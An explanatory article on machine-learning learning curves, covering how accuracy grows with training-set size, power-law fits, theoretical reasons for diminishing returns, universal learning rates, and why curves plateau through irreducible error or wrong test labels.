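# Learning curves and the data plateau: why the size of a training set cannot be fixed in advance

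## Training-set size and the learning curve

In machine learning, a learning curve shows how well a model performs on new data as its training set grows. Engineers plot one to judge whether more data would help and to estimate how much a project needs before the model is good enough to use. Most learning curves climb steeply at first and then flatten, but how quickly they climb and where they level off vary widely across tasks and models.

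### Labelled examples, loss and the test set

Learning curves come up mostly in supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, each a question paired with its answer. For a spam filter, an example might be the text of an email with the label "spam" or "not spam". The training-set size, n, is the number of labelled examples the model trains on. During training, an algorithm repeatedly computes the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

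A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a model will do well on new ones, because a flexible model can memorise its training examples. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled examples, the test set, and score the finished model on those. When a model has to pick one of several categories, the usual score is accuracy, the share of correct predictions. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model that gets 40 of 50 predictions right has an accuracy of 80%. Its error rate is the remaining 20%.

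In an Intel study, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model to read a message and pick one of several named options, such as the departments that might handle a support ticket. A language model had written both the messages and the labels. The training pool held 2,818 examples and the test set another 1,065. The model had already been through a round of general training, and it got 69.4% of the test items right before training on any of the pool. Its accuracy rose to 74.3% with 143 examples from the pool, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413, and 86.9% with the whole pool. Plotted against the training-set size n, these scores are an estimate of a learning curve.

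### The definition

It is only an estimate because a training set is a random draw. Two teams that each label 500 emails will label different emails, train slightly different models and measure different accuracies. The definition averages over this luck. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, write S_n for a training set of n examples drawn independently from one source, and A(S_n) for the model that a training algorithm A produces from it. R is the loss to expect from that model on new examples from the same source. The learning curve is then

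R̄(n) = E[ R(A(S_n)) ],

where E stands for the average over all the training sets of size n that the source could have produced. If the loss counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R̄(n) is the expected error rate, and the expected accuracy is V(n) = 1 − R̄(n). V can also stand for other scores in which higher is better.

In this definition, the algorithm A stays the same along the whole curve, so a different model or training recipe has a different curve. The training examples and the new examples are also assumed to come independently from the same source. Google calls this second assumption "the ideal gas of machine learning" because it is useful in theory but almost never exactly true.

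### How to estimate it

Nobody can average over every possible training set, so people sample. They choose a range of sizes, draw several random training sets at each size, train a new model on each set, score the models on held-out data, and average the scores at each size.

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, plotted a learning curve at an unusual scale. In their data challenge, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands would have a child within three years, some using a survey and others using population registers with about four million training records. The organisers took the best register-based model and retrained it on 30 random subsamples at each training size. They scored every version on the same held-out people and plotted the mean F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of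 actual births that the model predicted. When trained on 987 records, the number of people in the survey sample with known outcomes, the model scored 0.50. On the full register it scored 0.59, and most of that gain had come by about 100,000 records.

Training is repeated at each size because a single run can mislead. scikit-learn's *Validation curves*, a documentation page for the Python library, gives a small example using the classic data set of 150 measured irises. It splits the flowers into five parts, tests on each part in turn, and trains on 50, 80 or 110 of the remaining flowers. With 50 training flowers, the five scores range from 93% to 100%, so the score from a single run would depend on which part was used for testing. Over all five parts, the model classifies 147 of the 150 flowers correctly when trained on 50, and only one more when trained on 80 or 110.

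The number of repeats at each training-set size depends on how much computation each one takes. For *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves for small tabular data sets, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) used 25 repeats at each size. Khan and Misri had to retrain a network of about 395 million weights for every run, so they ran most sizes only once. But they used nested subsets, in which each larger training set contains the smaller ones, so that the change from one size to the next reflects the added examples rather than an entirely different sample.

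Because gains shrink as n grows, it makes sense to space the training-set sizes by a constant factor instead of a constant amount, and to plot n on a logarithmic axis. Viering and Loog point out that a linear axis can hide small but real gains at large n.

Many training methods have hyperparameters, settings that the engineer chooses before training, and the best choice can depend strongly on the training-set size n. Viering and Loog recommend choosing them afresh at every size, because settings tuned once on the full data would make the small-n end of the curve look worse than it is. Yan and colleagues warn of a leak that has the opposite effect. If a program fills in missing values using statistics from the whole data set, a model supposedly trained on 100 examples has also used information from thousands. They accept this for choosing between models on data already in hand, but not for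 finding out how much data to collect.

A last difficulty is that the subsamples come from a finite pool. Subsamples nearly as large as the pool share most of their examples, and subsamples of the full size are identical. Khan and Misri trained four times on all 2,818 examples and got accuracies between 86.8% and 86.9%. That spread reflects only the randomness of the training process, not how much accuracy would vary with a different 2,818 examples.

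### The other curve with the same name

Many people, especially those who work with neural networks, use "learning curve" for a plot of performance against training time. Viering and Loog call that a training curve, and Google's glossary has an entry for a similar plot, the loss curve. A training curve tracks one model on a fixed training set as its weights are updated. It can flatten because the model has learned all it can from those examples, so a flat training curve doesn't show that more examples wouldn't help.

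An experiment can easily confuse the effects of too little data and too little training. Neural networks usually train for a set number of epochs, or full passes through the training set, and update their weights after each small batch, so fewer examples mean fewer updates. In Khan and Misri's study, the smallest subset got 12 updates and the full pool got 160, so a low score at 143 examples could reflect either problem. They checked by giving two of the small subsets as many updates as the full pool. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points at both 143 and 564 examples. With one run each, these gains are too small to distinguish from chance, since two ordinary runs at 564 examples had differed by 2.3 points.

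### A formula for the curve

It helps to have an equation for the shape. The most common is a power law that approaches a ceiling:

V(n) = a − b·n^(−g).

Here a is the asymptote, the score the curve would approach with unlimited data of the same kind. The term b·n^(−g) is the excess error, the gap between a and the score at size n. The scale of the gap is set by b, and the exponent g sets how fast it shrinks as n grows. For example, if a = 0.90, b = 0.8 and g = 0.4, then V(n) = 0.90 − 0.8·n^(−0.4).

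| n | Excess error | V(n) | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.127 | 0.773 | |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.850 | 7.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.880 | 3.0 points |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the excess error by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, wherever on the curve it starts. This constant ratio is characteristic of a power law. The first step in the table takes 900 new labels and the next takes 9,000, so the second step reduces the excess error by only about a twenty-fifth as much per label. With g = 0.2, the same tenfold increase would leave 63% of the excess error, and with g = 1 only 10%.

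The power law often fits learning curves, but nobody has shown that it must hold. *The Shape of Learning Curves* lists 14 formulas that researchers have tried, including exponentials and logarithms. Studies that compare them often find that the power law with a ceiling fits well, though an exponential did better in one comparison on 121 data sets. Some curves fit none of the smooth formulas, because performance gets worse at some point as data is added or improves in a sudden jump. Applied work still uses the power law with a ceiling. For example, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) fitted it to models that detect disease in chest X-rays in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*

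### From Ebbinghaus to handwritten digits

Learning curves are older than computers. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published curves of how many repetitions a person needs to memorise lists of meaningless syllables as the lists get longer. The English term "learning curve" appeared in 1903. Frank Rosenblatt applied it to his perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, but he meant what is now called a training curve. Viering and Loog think Foley was possibly the first to plot an experimental learning curve in the present sense.

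By 1993 a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories was using such curves to make predictions. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues wanted to know whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of computer time on the full database of 60,000 digits. They modelled the test error as a power law falling towards an asymptote, and the training error as its mirror image, rising towards the same value. If the two are mirror images, their sum is constant at twice the asymptotic error, and their difference shrinks as a pure power of the training-set size. Both are then straight lines on logarithmic axes, which can be drawn from a few runs on small training sets. After training on up to 12,000 digits, the group already knew that the new network would beat the old one, and they predicted by extrapolation that its error at 60,000 digits would be less than half the old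 network's. They ran the full training, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

### Having to name a number first

Cortes and colleagues already had 60,000 labelled digits, so they risked wasting only computer time. A project that still has to obtain its labels is in a worse position, because someone must plan how many to get before any model exists to test.

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) consider 100,000 street images with ten cars in each. If an annotator takes 15 to 40 seconds to outline a car, the job takes between 170 and 460 days of round-the-clock work, or three times as many days for one person working eight-hour shifts. A team pays for labels it does not need if it orders too many images, but ordering too few means starting another round of collection, which for self-driving cars involves sending out a fleet of drivers again.

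Prices vary widely with the kind of label. In the project described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people compared two answers from a language model and marked the better one, at $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months. Examples of rare categories cost far more because annotators must read many unsuitable texts to find one that fits. In an illustrative budget from *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), finding 1,000 examples of a rare category costs about €2,800 if 7.5% of the texts qualify and about €20,800 if only 1% do. These figures exclude the final labelling, and guidelines, training and supervision add €5,200.

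Some annotation work is contracted out. The US Department of Commerce invited bids in May 2026 for *Data Annotation and Judgment Set Development* (2026), and a bidder can hardly price such a job without some idea of how much annotation it involves.

With the curve in hand, the volume would be simple arithmetic. The required size n* for a target score V* follows from turning the power law round:

n* = (b / (a − V*))^(1/g).

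On the example curve, a target of 0.85 needs about 1,000 labels, 0.88 about 10,000 and 0.89 about 57,000. At 70 cents a label, that is roughly $700, $7,100 and $40,000. No number of labels is enough for 0.90, because the curve never reaches it. But the calculation needs a, b and g, which come from training models on labelled data. Khan and Misri found no published figures for their kind of model and labels, so they measured the curve themselves, when they already had 2,818 labelled examples.

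## Why each additional example helps less

The power law describes how the excess error shrinks but not why. An explanation can start with a learner that only memorizes its training examples, because its entire learning curve can be derived in a few lines of probability.

### A learner that only remembers

In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) models learning as a series of encounters with situations, some more common than others. In the simplest version, a learner handles a situation correctly if and only if it has met that situation at least once. For example, if a support desk's customers asked a fixed set of questions, always in the same words, the learner could route "How do I reset my password?" after seeing one labelled copy in training, but could not route a question missing from its training set.

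Number the situations k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let p_k be the probability that the next case is situation k. A training set of n independent examples misses situation k with probability (1 − p_k)^n. The unmastered share, which is the probability that the next case is one the learner has never met, is therefore

x(n) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n,

where the sum runs over all situations. The learner's score is V(n) = 1 − x(n). Its asymptote is 1, so x(n) is also its excess error.

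One more example lowers x(n) by Σ p_k² (1 − p_k)^n on average. This amount shrinks as n grows because the next example is increasingly likely to repeat a situation already seen, which teaches this learner nothing. The situations still missing are also mostly rare, so a new one covers only a small part of future cases.

How quickly the gains shrink depends on how common the various situations are. If there are K of them and all are equally likely, every p_k is 1/K and the sum reduces to

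x(n) = (1 − 1/K)^n ≈ e^(−n/K),

which is an exponential curve. With K = 1,000, the unmastered share is 37% after 1,000 examples, 5% after 3,000 and 0.005% after 10,000. Each halving takes about 690 more examples, however many came before.

Customers do not ask all questions equally often, though. Word frequencies and many other kinds of data roughly follow Zipf's law, under which an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Suppose that

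p_k = c·k^(−(1+s)),

where k now ranks the situations from most to least common, s is a positive number that sets how fast the frequencies fall, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. A training set of n examples almost certainly contains the situations that come up much more often than once in n cases, and it misses most of those that come up much less often. The boundary lies near the rank r at which p_r = 1/n, so r = (c·n)^(1/(1+s)). The probabilities of all the rarer situations add up to about (c/s)·r^(−s). Putting in the value of r shows that the unmastered share falls in proportion to

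n^(−s/(1+s)).

This is a power-law curve with exponent g = s/(1+s). Novikov replaces the sum with an integral and gets the same exponent, along with the constant factor. For s = 1, where the second most common situation is a quarter as common as the first and the third is a ninth as common, the result is x(n) ≈ 0.69·n^(−0.5).

| n | Unmastered share, 1,000 equally common situations | Unmastered share, frequencies falling as 1/k² |
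|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.69% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.22% |

The learner in the right-hand column starts far ahead because one situation makes up 61% of its cases. After that, it can improve only by learning rarer situations, which take many more examples to cover. Its first 10,000 examples cover most of the 78 most common situations, but covering the 780 most common takes about a million.

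Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived this exponent for a classifier that stores every example it sees, and simulated data agreed with it. He also tested the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a standard test collection. More than half of the different words in this text occur only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well, but at large n the error fell faster than the fitted curve because the text contains a finite number of different words. Each word's contribution to the error decays exponentially, quickly for common words and slowly for rare ones, and the sum of these decays looks like a power law until only the rarest words are left. A power law can therefore fit part of a learning curve but fail at larger n.

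When labels are noisy, two copies of the same question can carry different labels, so the learner has to take an average or a majority vote over repeats. Hutter shows that this adds a term to the excess error that falls as 1/n for squared loss. The curve then no longer falls exponentially, even with a finite list of equally common situations. A Zipf curve keeps its exponent, because the error from rare situations already falls more slowly than this term.

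### Learners that generalise

Unlike this model, a useful classifier correctly handles many messages it has never seen, even though people phrase the same request in many ways. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation and the transfer of skill between situations. One possible fix, which Hutter discusses, is to group similar inputs into cells and treat each cell as one situation. The formula then stays almost the same, provided the cells don't change as n grows. A real learner would probably split its cells more finely as examples accumulate, which would affect the exponent.

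Novikov cites a classical result for a learner that assumes only that the function it has to learn is smooth, with two bounded derivatives. In the worst case, its squared error falls as n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input variables. The exponent is −0.8 with one variable, −0.29 with ten and −0.04 with a hundred, because the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Images have many thousands of pixels, so deep networks would hardly learn from them at all unless they used some further structure in the data.

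The theory is most detailed for kernel methods, which predict a new label from the training labels by giving more weight to examples with similar inputs. The similarity measure determines a list of patterns, from broad to fine, and the function to be learned is a mixture of them. Broad patterns can be learned from a few examples, while finer ones need more. If the contributions of the patterns fall off as a power of their rank, the error falls as a power of n. This resembles the argument for the memoriser, with ever finer patterns in place of ever rarer situations, except that kernel methods generalise.

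Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, object that kernel methods are too weak to account for modern language and vision models. They instead study deep networks trained on artificial data generated by a kind of grammar. Each sequence starts as a label, which a rule replaces with a short string of symbols. Further rules replace each symbol with a string of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the visible sequence, much as "sentence" expands into phrases and then into words. All rules are equally common except at one level, where their frequencies follow Zipf's law.

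In the classification task, a network sees a sequence and has to recover its label. It can work upwards from strings to the hidden symbols they stand for, because strings that stand for the same symbol tend to occur with the same labels. A rule becomes learnable once there are enough examples to distinguish its statistical effect from chance. If all rules are equally common, they become learnable at about the same training set size n, so the error stays high for a long time and then drops. If the frequencies of the rules follow Zipf's law, the network learns the common ones first, and the error falls as n^(−s/(1+s)), the same exponent as for a memoriser, even though almost no sequence appears twice.

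The power law begins only when the number of training examples n is well above v·m^(L−1), for a hierarchy with L levels, v symbols on each level and m rules for each symbol. With two levels, this threshold is 625 examples for v = m = 25 and 10,000 for v = m = 100. Cagnetta and colleagues trained image-style networks on such data, and the results closely followed the predicted curves.

The exponent has a different origin when the task is to predict the last symbol from the ones before it, as language models do. Symbols further back in the sequence are more weakly connected to the last one, so a network needs more data to make use of them. In one setting Cagnetta and colleagues tested, with v = 32, m = 8 and rules that each produce two symbols, using one more level of the hierarchy takes about m² = 64 times as much data and reduces the excess loss to about m/v, or a quarter, of its previous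 value. Since 64^(1/3) = 4, the exponent is 1/3. Changing the frequencies of the rules changed the loss that the curve approached but not the exponent, both in theory and in the transformers they trained.

The grammar is much simpler than real language, where the shape of the tree varies and context matters in ways that no tree captures. Still, the results show that the same kind of data can produce different exponents for different tasks. Different mechanisms can also produce nearly the same curve, so nobody can tell from the curve alone which mechanism produced it. Novikov derives near-identical power laws from differences in how common situations are, from differences between individual learners, and from differences in how quickly the components of an error shrink during training.

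### The price of halving the excess error

Whatever its origin, the exponent determines how expensive progress is. Let the excess error at size n be b·n^(−g), and ask by what factor q the training set has to grow to halve it:

b·(q·n)^(−g) = ½·b·n^(−g).

Both b and n cancel, which leaves q^g = 2 and so

q = 2^(1/g).

With g = 1, halving the excess error takes twice the data. With g = 0.5 it takes four times as much, with g = 0.35 about seven times, and with g = 0.07 about 20,000 times. Each further halving multiplies the data by the same factor, whatever the starting size. At g = 0.5, for example, a project with 10,000 labels needs 40,000 labels in total for one halving and 160,000 for two. On an exponential curve, by contrast, every halving takes the same number of additional examples.

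Doubling the data multiplies the excess error by 2^(−g), which is 0.5 at g = 1, 0.78 at g = 0.35 and 0.95 at g = 0.07. Manufacturers have known a similar rule since 1936, when the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction.

Differentiating the power law b·n^(−g) shows that the next label removes a fraction g/n of the remaining excess error. On the example curve from the previous section, where g = 0.4, the 100 labels after the first 10,000 remove about 0.4% of the excess error. At 10,000 labels that error is two percentage points, so the extra 100 add less than a hundredth of a point of accuracy.

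All of this concerns only the excess error, which is the gap between the error rate and its asymptote. On the example curve, going from 10,000 labels to 57,000 halves that gap but lowers the error rate only from 12% to 11%.

### Measured exponents

The best-known measurements come from Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, the Chinese technology company. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they used about 50 years of processor time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained on random subsets of each training set, roughly doubling the subset size at each step over a hundredfold to thousandfold range, and searched for the best model size at each step. Error fell as a power law in training set size. Most of the measured exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas older theory had mostly predicted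 0.5 or 1.

| Task | Measure of error | g | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | right answer not among the top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Image classification | first guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Language model, by character | cross-entropy loss | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
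| Language model, by word | cross-entropy loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

The two rows for image classification come from the same networks and images, so even the choice of score changes the exponent. The choice of network mattered less. Two quite different designs for word-level language models had nearly identical exponents, as did two designs for speech recognition. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design shifts the whole curve down without making it steeper.

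They also divided the curve into three regions. In the small-data region, a model has too few examples to do better than guessing. Their image classifiers were still at that level with fewer than about 25 images for each of 1,000 categories. The power-law region comes next, followed by an irreducible-error region, where the error has reached its lowest possible value. They saw this last region only in toy problems, not in the four applications, although models of fixed size did level off. A speech model with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

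These numbers have been influential, but the model grew along with the data, so they describe a procedure that picks a new model size for each n, not one fixed model. When Hestness and colleagues held the size of a translation model fixed and added an asymptote to the formula, they got exponents of 0.36 for 17 million weights and 0.30 for 48 million, against 0.128 for the growing model. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog point out that the Baidu team neither compared the power law with other formulas nor reported how well it fitted. They also mention a later study of image classifiers and similar networks that fitted error rates with an asymptote and found exponents of 0.3 and 0.7. OpenAI's 2020 scaling experiments also found power laws, provided that model size and training time grew with the data.

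Leaving out the asymptote makes the excess error appear to fall more slowly than it does. In Khan and Misri's 2026 measurements, the error rate fell from 25.7% at 143 examples to 13.1% at 2,818, which is consistent with accuracy eventually reaching 100% or levelling off at 90%. If it would reach 100%, the exponent is about 0.23, and halving the remaining error would take more than 20 times the data. If it would level off at 90%, the excess error fell from 15.7 points to 3.1, the exponent is about 0.54, and halving the excess would take less than 4 times the data.

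### How slow learning can be

Some exponents are as low as 0.07, and without assumptions about the data, there is no limit on how slowly a model can learn. Devroye (1982) proved this for every learning rule in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*. For any rule and any sequence of positive numbers that falls towards zero, however slowly, there is a data source on which the rule's error exceeds the best achievable error by more than the nth number in the sequence, for infinitely many training-set sizes n.

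Suppose there are K equally common situations, and a coin toss decides the correct label of each. The labels in the training set then carry no information about the other situations, so any rule is right half the time, on average, on situations it has not met. After n training examples, its expected error, averaged over all possible coin tosses, is at least ½·(1 − 1/K)^n, so it must be at least that high for at least one outcome of the tosses. With a billion situations and 100 million examples, the bound is 45%. A perfect classifier still exists, since every situation has one correct label.

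That source is bad for one particular n, and any sensible rule would master it with enough examples. Devroye's stronger result concerns a single source on which learning stays slow for ever. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) also stress this difference. Such a source needs a very heavy tail of rare situations. For example, if the frequencies fall only as 1/(k·(log k)²), the unmastered share falls roughly as 1/log n, which is slower than any power law. Halving that share then means squaring the number of examples, from 1,000 to about a million, and to about a trillion for the next halving.

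Devroye concluded that every result about the speed of learning has to assume something about where the data come from. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) assumed that a known set of candidate classifiers contains one that is perfect, or contains classifiers as close to perfect as one likes. They proved that, apart from a few trivial cases, the best possible learning curve for each such set falls at one of three rates: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly.

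A finite set of candidates gives the exponential rate. If every imperfect candidate is wrong on at least a fraction e of cases, the chance that a given one fits all n training examples is at most (1 − e)^n. With 1,000 candidates and e = 2%, the chance that any imperfect candidate fits all the examples is at most about 4% for 500 examples and less than two in a million for 1,000.

When the task is to find a threshold on a number line, the error rate falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Suppose every temperature above some unknown value counts as a fever, and the learner places its cut-off between the highest normal reading and the lowest feverish one in the training set. It can misjudge a new reading only if that reading falls between those two, which would make it the closest to the true threshold on its side. At most two of the n + 1 readings can be the closest on their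 side, and each reading is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of a mistake is at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.2% with 999 examples. Bousquet and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can beat the 1/n rate on every source of this kind.

The third rate applies when the set of candidates contains essentially every possible classifier. Learning still succeeds eventually, but nobody can guarantee in advance how many examples it will take.

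In all three cases the constants depend on the data source. Older worst-case bounds instead have to hold for the least favourable source at each n, so they can be much more pessimistic than the learning curve for any single source. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three-way split to problems with more than two categories.

A perfect candidate rarely exists when labels are noisy, so later work replaced the error with the gap between it and the best candidate's error. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, studied the common strategy of picking whichever candidate makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. They again found exponential and arbitrarily slow rates, but the middle rate is now slightly faster than 1/√n. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) showed that the best possible algorithms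 have exactly four rates. Finite sets of candidates keep the exponential rate. Some infinite sets come arbitrarily close to it without reaching it, others are faster than 1/√n by a margin that can be arbitrarily small, and the rest can be arbitrarily slow. At the rate just faster than 1/√n, halving the gap can therefore take nearly four times as many examples, compared with twice as many at the middle rate when a perfect candidate exists.

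Measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 mean that the curves fall more slowly than 1/√n, so they do not match the middle rate. Hutter notes that models with a fixed, finite number of parameters should have exponents of 0.5 or 1 once the data greatly outnumber the parameters. He conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, which no finite model can fully capture. The measured curves may also not have reached their final rate. A network with 395 million 32-bit weights is formally a finite set of candidates, so its curve should eventually become exponential. But the argument for finite sets becomes informative only when the number of candidates times (1 − e)^n drops below 1, which takes more than 80 billion examples at e = 10%. No annotation project will collect that many, and with fewer examples the curve could fall at almost any rate.

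Even a fixed learning rule has no exponent of its own. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* describes two problems on which its exact curve is known. In one, two equally common classes lie far apart. The rule then fails only if all n training examples come from the wrong class, so its error is 2^(−n), which is about 0.1% after ten examples. In the other, the classes overlap along a line, and the error is

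1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

Here the error rate approaches one third, and the excess error falls roughly as 1.5/n², a power law with g = 2. The same code produces an exponential curve on one problem and a power law on the other. Experiments on artificial data have found a similar split in neural networks, with exponential curves for yes-or-no inputs and power laws for continuous ones.

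For a project deciding how many examples to label, an exponent borrowed from another study is at best a guess. The exponent can change with the frequency of rare cases, the task, the score, the way the model grows with the data and the assumed asymptote. A small difference in the exponent can greatly change how much data is needed. Halving the excess error takes 10 times the data at g = 0.3 and 32 times at g = 0.2. A project can find out which exponent applies only by training on several sizes of its own data.

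## Why a learning curve flattens

The example curve V(n) = 0.90 − 0.8·n^(−0.4) keeps rising and never reaches 0.90, but on a plot that ends at 10,000 labels it seems to level off. People use "flat" for two different things. The asymptote, a, is the limit the curve approaches, here 0.90. A practical plateau, or saturation, is a range of training-set sizes where more data of the same kind brings no gain that matters or that the test can measure. Where the plateau begins depends on the threshold someone chooses.

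### Where a plateau begins

Suppose a project cares about more data only if doubling the training set adds at least δ to the score. On a power law, going from n to 2n labels adds b·n^(−g)·(1 − 2^(−g)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the size at which the plateau begins:

n = (b·(1 − 2^(−g)) / δ)^(1/g).

| Smallest gain per doubling that counts | Example curve's plateau begins at |
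|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,650 labels |
| 0.5 points | 9,300 labels |
| 0.1 points | 520,000 labels |

A learning curve can also look flat because the test set is too small to detect further gains. With 1,000 test items and an accuracy of 88%, the 95% confidence interval is about two points either way. The example curve has only two points left to gain after 10,000 labels, so such a test could miss all of that gain. Scoring two models on the same items reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. On the same 4,861 items, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.39 points, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to +0.95. That interval includes zero, so a learning curve that rose by 0.39 points on that test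 would be just as hard to tell from a flat one.

How flat the curve looks also depends on the horizontal axis. If n runs from 100 to 10,000 on a linear axis, the first tenth of the plot shows about 70% of the climb. The last tenth, from 9,000 to 10,000 labels, shows a rise of 0.09 points, which looks like a horizontal line. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 1,000 to 10,000 labels fills half the plot, and accuracy rises by three points across it. The next step of the same width would add another 1.2 points. The logarithmic plot makes it easier to see whether the curve is still rising, but it also makes it easy to overlook that each step to the right takes ten times as many labels as the one before.

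A learning curve that is flat by a stated threshold may have flattened because the added examples repeat old ones or come from a generator with little variety. The six causes below can flatten a curve even when every added example is new.

### Irreducible error

Suppose 70% of the customers who write "my payment failed" need the billing department and the other 30% need technical support. If nothing else in the message separates them, the best predictor always chooses billing and is wrong 30% of the time. If one message in five is of this kind, no model can get more than 94% of all messages right. Statisticians call the other 6% the Bayes error. More labels would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but they would not reduce this error.

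If careful experts disagree when they see only what the model sees, some of the model's error may be irreducible. In the word-sense study, three professional lexicographers independently reviewed the hardest items. Their agreement was 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disputes concerned senses that the dictionary, WordNet, separates more finely than competent readers do. Expert disagreement is only a hint of irreducible error, though, since vague guidelines can also cause it.

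The remedy is to change the task. Richer inputs help if they contain the missing information. When Philippov and colleagues added the five sentences before the target sentence and the one after it, the accuracy of two versions of Google's open model Gemma 4 rose by 0.91 and 0.78 points. Coarser labels help if the finer distinctions don't matter. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% on WordNet's fine senses and 98.7% after the researchers merged senses that readers confuse.

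*Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves that no method can estimate the irreducible error from a labelled sample at a guaranteed rate, which limits how well such an estimate can be used to judge a model's error. For any estimation method and any rate of convergence, however slow, there is a data source on which the estimate's expected error is at least as large as that rate for infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye proved a similar result for the speed of learning.

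A simpler argument, for one fixed sample size, shows why the irreducible error is hard to estimate. Imagine a billion equally common situations and 10,000 labelled examples. In one world, a fresh coin toss decides the label of every example, so the irreducible error is 50%. In the other, a single coin toss permanently decides the label of each situation, so the irreducible error is zero. The two worlds can be told apart only if some situation occurs twice in the sample, and there is a 95% chance that none does. Without a repeat, an estimate of 25% is off by 25 points in both worlds, and moving it closer to the truth in one moves it away from the truth in the other by the same amount. Averaged over the two worlds, any method's estimate is therefore off by at least about 24 points.

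An estimate of the Bayes error rate can have a guaranteed margin of error under assumptions about the density of each class, though no sample can confirm that those assumptions hold. *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (Honorio and Jaakkola, 2013) assumes that each density changes only gradually with the input. Its method divides the range of an input variable into bins, counts both classes in each bin and adds up the smaller shares. The guaranteed margin shrinks roughly as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of examples per class, so a margin ten times narrower takes about 10,000 times the data. For one input variable and two equally common classes, the main term of the bound is about nine percentage points with 10,000 examples per class and one point with 100 million. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019), which also makes assumptions about the densities,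 gives a simple estimator with a known rate of convergence and an ensemble version that reaches the best possible rate.

The true error of any existing model is an upper bound on the irreducible error, so a better model can prove that an old plateau was not the limit. Repeated failures to improve on a plateau cannot prove that it is the limit, so in practice people attribute it to irreducible error by ruling out the other causes.

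### Wrong labels in the test set

Let A be a model's true accuracy on a two-class problem, and let a share r of the test labels be wrong, at random and independently of the model's mistakes. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, because with two classes they then agree. Its measured score is

A·(1 − r) + (1 − A)·r = r + (1 − 2r)·A.

In a two-class task where a fraction r = 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%. Each point of true accuracy gained raises the score by 0.9 points. With r = 20%, a perfect model scores 80% and each point gained raises the score by only 0.6, so the curve looks lower and flatter than it is. With many classes, a model's wrong answer rarely matches the wrong label, so the score is close to A·(1 − r), where A is the true accuracy.

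In word sense disambiguation, for example, the best supervised systems scored between 79% and 83% on the standard English test for years, and researchers competed on model design while treating the labels as correct. Philippov and colleagues scored fixed predictions against the original labels, a 2022 correction and their own 2026 correction.

| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | 2026 correction |
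|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH beats both language models on the original labels but trails them by about ten points on the newest. For the 2026 correction, three lexicographers reviewed items that models had flagged as suspicious and decided each by majority vote, changing 211 labels and removing 56 items. GPT-5.5 did much of the flagging, so the corrections might favour it, but Claude Fable 5, which came out after the flagging, gained 3.3 points from them, against 3.8 for GPT-5.5. The lexicographers did not check a random sample of unflagged items, so some errors probably remain.

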